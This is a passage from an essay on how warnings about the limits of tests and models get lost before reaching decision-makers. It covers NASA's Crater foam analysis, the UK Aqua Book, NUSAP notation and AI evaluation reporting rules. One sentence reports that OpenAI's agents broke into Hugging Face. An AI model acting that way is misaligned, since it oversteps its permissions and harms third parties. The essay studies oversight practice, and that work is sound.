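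| Novices in the laboratory | "Mid-2025" in the title; wide interval | The trial was not part of a model launch | Writers may apply it to newer models or keep only half of it | Layers of retelling, if the caveat disappears |
| Astra in simulation | Pre-release model, simulation, filters off | OpenAI's launch post reported its own test, with 0% | The Next Web kept the conditions | No clear loss; two tests with different domains |

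The briefing format may have contributed to the loss of caveats, but it does not stand out as the main cause in any row. The qualifications were thinnest on the front page of a system card and in the opening paragraph of a launch post, which are prominent places with little room. But for ARC-AGI-3, others fitted the missing caveat into less space.

### When a caveat changed a release

METR's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol does not seem to have affected the model's release. OpenAI first previewed the model to a small group of partners, but says it did so because the US government asked. METR also judged that the model had not reached the Critical threshold, so OpenAI could accept that the time horizon was useless and still release the model.

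A doubt about Astra had more effect, although it was worded like a caveat on a reassuring result. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

It probably helped that OpenAI stated the doubt as its conclusion and that its framework's rules for the Critical level gave the company a way to act on it. The Columbia engineers' doubt about Crater triggered no such rule.

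But the caveat did not stop the release. OpenAI began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organizations on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and business customers within days. It is hard to say how much of the caution came from the wording or the framework, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. Its executives, like Discovery's managers in 2005, had a recent example of the danger.

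## Rules that make a warning travel with the result

Each rule for keeping warnings attached to results suits a particular way of losing them. If a warning gets lost in a report's layout, a required field gives it a fixed place. If it gets lost in retelling, it helps to store it with the result or to let the evaluator speak directly to decision-makers. If people hold it back because it is unwelcome, someone needs a duty to deliver it or a protected right to do so. If readers already see too many warnings, more required fields will make things worse.

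### NASA's standard for models

The Diaz Team, which NASA asked to apply the Columbia findings to the whole agency, reported in January 2004 that NASA should treat anomalies as problems until proven otherwise and test whether its communication practices worked. One of the team's proposed actions led to NASA's standard for models and simulations, which was first issued in interim form in December 2006 and last revised in March 2024. In an earlier edition, NASA said it aimed to make violations of a model's limits "apparent to decision makers".

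NASA now requires analysts to warn decision-makers explicitly if a model was used outside its tested range, missed acceptance criteria set in advance, or has known defects, if the software produced error messages, or if anyone waived part of the standard. Each warning must include at least a rough estimate of how much the problem affects the result. If the records that would show whether a warning applies are missing, the analyst must give the warning anyway. This puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the model, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove there was danger.

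The report must also rate the work from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, five for the model and six for this use of it. One of the six compares the proposed use with the tested range and with earlier uses. A use inside the domain of validity and nearly identical to earlier ones gets a 4. NASA sets no minimum rating.

The foam analysis shows what these rules add. The entries below draw on the limits that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published for Crater.

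| Required in the report | Accurate entry for the foam analysis | What Boeing's slides contained |
|---|---|---|
| Type of limit exceeded, extent and consequences | Volume up to 640 times the largest test piece; diameter three times the formula's maximum; error of unknown size and direction | The two volumes, at the bottom of one slide |
| Estimate of uncertainty, or a statement that none exists | "No estimate is available" | A remark that Crater was conservative because of the "large number of unknowns" |
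| Rating for this use of the model | 1 at most, because the foam was outside the formula's own limits | Nothing |
| Qualifications of the analysts | The engineer had used Crater twice before | Nothing |
| Findings of any technical review | No review by the experienced Crater team | Nothing |

The requirement to state the consequences would have taken the most thought. In Crater, the depth of the hole depends on how far the debris exceeds the speed needed to break a tile's coating:

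depth = K × (V − V*)^(2/3)

V is the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed that breaks the coating, and K stands for everything else, such as the size of the debris and the strength of the tile. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the full set of Boeing slides, lists V* for four sizes of test piece. V* falls from 542 feet per second for 0.11 cubic inches to 208 for 3 cubic inches. For the 1,920-cubic-inch piece, the slides use 33 feet per second, a value nobody had measured.

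With that value, Crater predicted a hole 3.37 inches deep, more than the thickness of any tile listed for the likely strike area. When the engineers doubled V*, the prediction fell to 2.49 inches, which would not quite have gone through the thicker tiles. They had extrapolated one of the formula's inputs as well as the formula itself, and the prediction depended heavily on that input. They had done the calculation that NASA's rule would later require, but they put it under a heading about an earlier flight and did not explain what it meant for this one.

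The warning about the wing's leading edge disappeared within the same set of slides. On the second slide, Parker and colleagues state that no test data exist for foam hitting the carbon panels. On the eighth, the formula based on ice predicts a hole 0.28 inches deep in panels 0.233 inches thick, but the engineers discounted this because foam is softer. On the last slide, the damage is "limited to coating based on soft SOFI" (the foam). That slide includes a caveat that a heat calculation was unfinished, but omits the two about missing tests.

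Read literally, NASA's rule would also cover Don McCormack's spoken summary to the Mission Management Team, since he was reporting a model's result to decision-makers. He could have given the full warning in perhaps twenty seconds.

But the standard has gaps. NASA programs have to follow it only if their own directives say so, and they can drop individual requirements with formal approval. ESRD, which sells engineering simulation software, objects that the 0-to-4 ratings measure the maturity of the process without showing managers how wrong the prediction could be. The objection is fair, but a low rating for use would still have been a useful warning about Crater, whose error nobody could have calculated.

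There is little evidence that the standard improves decisions. Discovery's managers acted on the warning about extrapolation in 2005, before the interim edition existed, so NASA could get a warning across without the standard. A proper test would compare similar decisions made with and without the required warnings, and nobody seems to have done one.

### The rail franchise and the Aqua Book

The British government wrote its rules after a costly failure in awarding a rail contract. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line over Virgin Trains, which already ran them. Virgin went to court, and in October the department cancelled the competition because it had found errors in its own calculations.

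The errors were in the size of a loan that each bidder's owners had to promise in case the franchise ran into trouble. Officials calculated it with a model that gave results in constant prices, but they treated the results as if they included inflation, so the loans came out too small. Sam Laidlaw, who led an inquiry for the department, found that ministers had approved the award without knowing about the flaws in the process. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

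A domain warning would not have caught the confusion of units, because that isn't extrapolation. But ministers, much like the Mission Management Team, had a conclusion and no account of how sound it was.

Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the models the government depended on most. In 2013 he recommended that each have a single named senior owner. He also recommended that when officials sent ministers an important result, they summarize the checks on the model and confirm that the owner was satisfied that its users understood its limitations and major assumptions. If there had been no time for proper checks, officials should say so.

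The UK Treasury built these ideas into the Aqua Book (2015), its guidance on producing analysis for government. The book divides responsibility among the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it, and an assurer who checks it. The commissioner shares responsibility for making sure that the work suits the decision. This addresses a weakness in NASA's standard, which places most of its requirements on the people who produce and report results. The Aqua Book expects commissioners to ask about an analysis's limits, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them.

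A named owner can still sign without reading the warning. In *Financial Modelling in Government* (2022), the National Audit Office found continuing weaknesses in how departments checked their models and dealt with uncertainty, seven years after the Aqua Book guidance came out. This doesn't show that the guidance had no effect, because nobody knows how the departments would have performed without it.

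### A notation for doubt

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed attaching the warning to the number itself by writing every important figure with five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (NUSAP). Spread is the ordinary error bar. Assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. Pedigree records where the figure came from, with scores from 0 to 4 for aspects such as the quality of the data. Experimental data score 4, and educated guesses score 1.

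The Crater prediction might look like this.

| Entry | Crater prediction |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 3.4 |
| Unit | Inches of tile |
| Spread | 2.5 to 3.4, for the two values of V* tried |
| Assessment | Too high in tests on small debris; reliability unknown for this piece |
| Pedigree | Data: 1 out of 4, because nobody had measured V* at this size |

The pedigree entry shows how good the underlying data are, which an error bar does not. A spread of 2.5 to 3.4 can look reliable even when the data behind it are guesses. The notation is short enough to fit on a slide, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave it out.

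In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch national environmental institute, accused it in the press of relying too much on models based on too few measurements. After the scandal, the institute adopted guidance on assessing and reporting uncertainty that drew partly on NUSAP. The notation has not become routine elsewhere, perhaps because judging pedigree takes time and analysts dislike giving their own work low scores. A reader can also still copy "3.4 inches" and leave out the other entries. To prevent that, an organization would have to refuse any figure that arrived without them.

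### Templates for AI evaluations

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives similar advice for AI tests. It is part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. The paper recommends that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the caveats, and any conflicts of interest.

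One of its examples concerns a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The error bar, a 95% interval, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. That error bar applies only to questions like those in the test. The entry on uses serves as a domain warning, because readers can learn from it whether the test represents a typical user, an expert or a criminal who asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

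ISED also advises evaluators to withhold some details, including dangerous questions, methods of defeating safeguards and test items that could leak into training data. It proposes separate versions of a report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. This is sensible, but a warning can get lost in each new version. An evaluator who removes a method of attack from the public version could easily remove the caveat that went with it, such as "we tried only two methods". The evaluator could safely publish the number of methods without describing them.

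STREAM (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well people did on the same test, and how they interpreted the results. These explanations would expose weak elicitation. The survey behind Audit Cards suggests that many reports barely describe elicitation.

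Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators have to fill in templates like these by hand and that the templates are not widely used. Their system collects published results automatically and attaches the known conditions to each score. For example, it links a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to a particular 500-question set, a category of advanced questions and a scoring rule. Researchers and policymakers see different views of the same record.

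The system also flags what is missing. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
- For results reported by both the developer and someone else, the other party gave these settings 16.6% of the time, and developers never did.
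- Only one organization had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

If a second evaluator reaches a different score, readers can see that the evaluation conditions matter even if neither report says so, but for nearly all results they have no second score to compare.

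Because the conditions stay with the score, nobody has to remember to repeat them. This helps keep them from being lost in retelling, as long as people consult the record. It helps less once a journalist copies only the score, 0.994, into an article. The system also can't recover a caveat that the evaluator never published. It can show a blank, which is less misleading than a score with nothing beside it, but readers can't tell from a blank whether the test was careless or just badly described.

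### What the law makes developers publish

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to a required domain warning. Developers must also explain how they made the decision, include a few randomly chosen examples of the model's answers in each test, and attach or link to available reports by outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive material.

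California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These required items do not expressly include the limits of the tests. A developer could comply by reporting that it had assessed the risk, found it low and involved two outside groups, without mentioning that the groups had access to the model for only five days.

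The Californian law offers some protection against this. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leaving out a serious caveat might make a summary misleading. But it excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which would cover many summaries that lost a caveat. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may later be able to compare the two versions, as the Butler review did with the Iraq dossier. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks.

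A duty to publish a summary gives outsiders a document to check, but caveats can get lost in it. The duty gives the developer a lawful reason to condense an evaluator's report, and journalists then quote the summary because it is shorter and official. The European arrangement is safer because a regulator holds the longer version and can notice what the summary omits. A legislature could get some of the same benefit with little effort by requiring developers to state the main limitation of each conclusion they summarize and to link to the evaluator's own text.

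Audit duties instead address whether the developer did what it claimed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of AI developers' compliance. An auditor working from a checklist could confirm that a company had written a system card without asking whether executives had heard its caveats. A useful audit would trace two or three results from the test log to the decision and report where each caveat was dropped.

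New York City has tried a combined duty on a smaller scale. Since 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. Employers can also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law. AI laws that let developers judge which risks are material give them similar discretion.

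### Letting the evaluator speak

Another approach is to let evaluators publish their own findings or brief the board of directors themselves, so that their caveats don't pass through a series of people who might each leave them out.

Outside evaluators of AI models often need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could redact METR's later study of its research. The European code tries to protect evaluators by letting them keep control over the publication of their findings. But an evaluator with full control could reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret. A compromise would let the developer remove specified kinds of detail within a fixed time, but never a statement about the test's limits or the evaluator's confidence.

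Boards could hear from AI evaluators directly, as they do from financial auditors. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the auditors of American public companies to report to a committee of independent directors, which also hires them. Before that, managers had often chosen the people who checked their accounts. An AI evaluator who reported to directors in the same way could tell them that the tests had lasted five days, even if the chief executive's summary left that out. She would still have to explain the warning clearly in a few minutes, and the directors might still discount it.

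An embedded evaluator goes further because she works inside the company and sees results as they come in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators this way. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which began a month before the pledge, is the best guide so far to what such access could achieve. METR's staff learned much more than a reader of a system card could, but redactions kept most of their best evidence from the public, so access alone doesn't settle what evaluators may publish. To help caveats reach decision-makers, the terms of access should let embedded evaluators read the briefing that executives receive and attach a page of their own.

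Other industries have long had inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and rotates them every few years to keep them objective. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked closely with the largest banks. He found that staff were afraid to speak up and that the search for consensus watered down their findings. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the company's assumptions, which would put them in the trough of MacKenzie's curve. They have their own managers too, so warnings could get lost in that hierarchy instead.

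### Do required fields become boilerplate?

The usual objection to mandatory caveats is that people will write whatever meets the requirement. ISED itself warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming. Readers also learn to skip overused warnings, so a rule that produced a caveat for every result could do more harm than no rule.

Company reports give the objection some support. Since 2005 American public companies have had to list their risk factors each year. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all the added length.

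But the risk-factor section can be useful when companies fill it in well. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016) that investors reacted more strongly to risk factors that named particular people, places and amounts. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to move risks that could apply to anyone to the end of the section, under a separate heading, and to add a summary of at most two pages when the section ran beyond fifteen. An AI regulator could copy the first rule by making developers separate caveats specific to a test from those that apply to every test.

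A better defence is to require the warning only when something triggers it. NASA's analysts don't have to attach a placard to a result if they stayed within the model's permitted uses and tested range, so a manager who sees a placard knows the analyst went outside those limits. But the analyst is often the one who decides whether the condition applies, and may not recognize the limit. An AI developer could use triggers that anyone can check, such as a change to the model after the test, or a test shorter than an agreed number of days.

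Medicine has the best evidence that required fields improve the first report. CONSORT is a checklist of what to report about a randomized trial. Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations of it in 2012 and found that trials in journals that endorsed the checklist reported 25 of 27 items more completely, although only five differences were statistically significant. The journals that endorsed it may also have been better in other ways.

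Rachel Adams and colleagues came close to answering whether a caveat survives the next retelling in *Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019). They worked with British press offices on 312 press releases about health research. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, or an added statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, about a fifth of the resulting news stories repeated it. When a release had no such statement, none of the stories included one. Releases with the caveat were no less likely to get news coverage.

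Changes to the press release's headline were more likely to carry over into the news. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it did not. These figures compare releases as the press offices sent them, so they could partly reflect differences between the offices, and the comparison based only on random assignment found much smaller effects. Still, they support stating a limit as the conclusion, so that the next person has no separate warning to drop.
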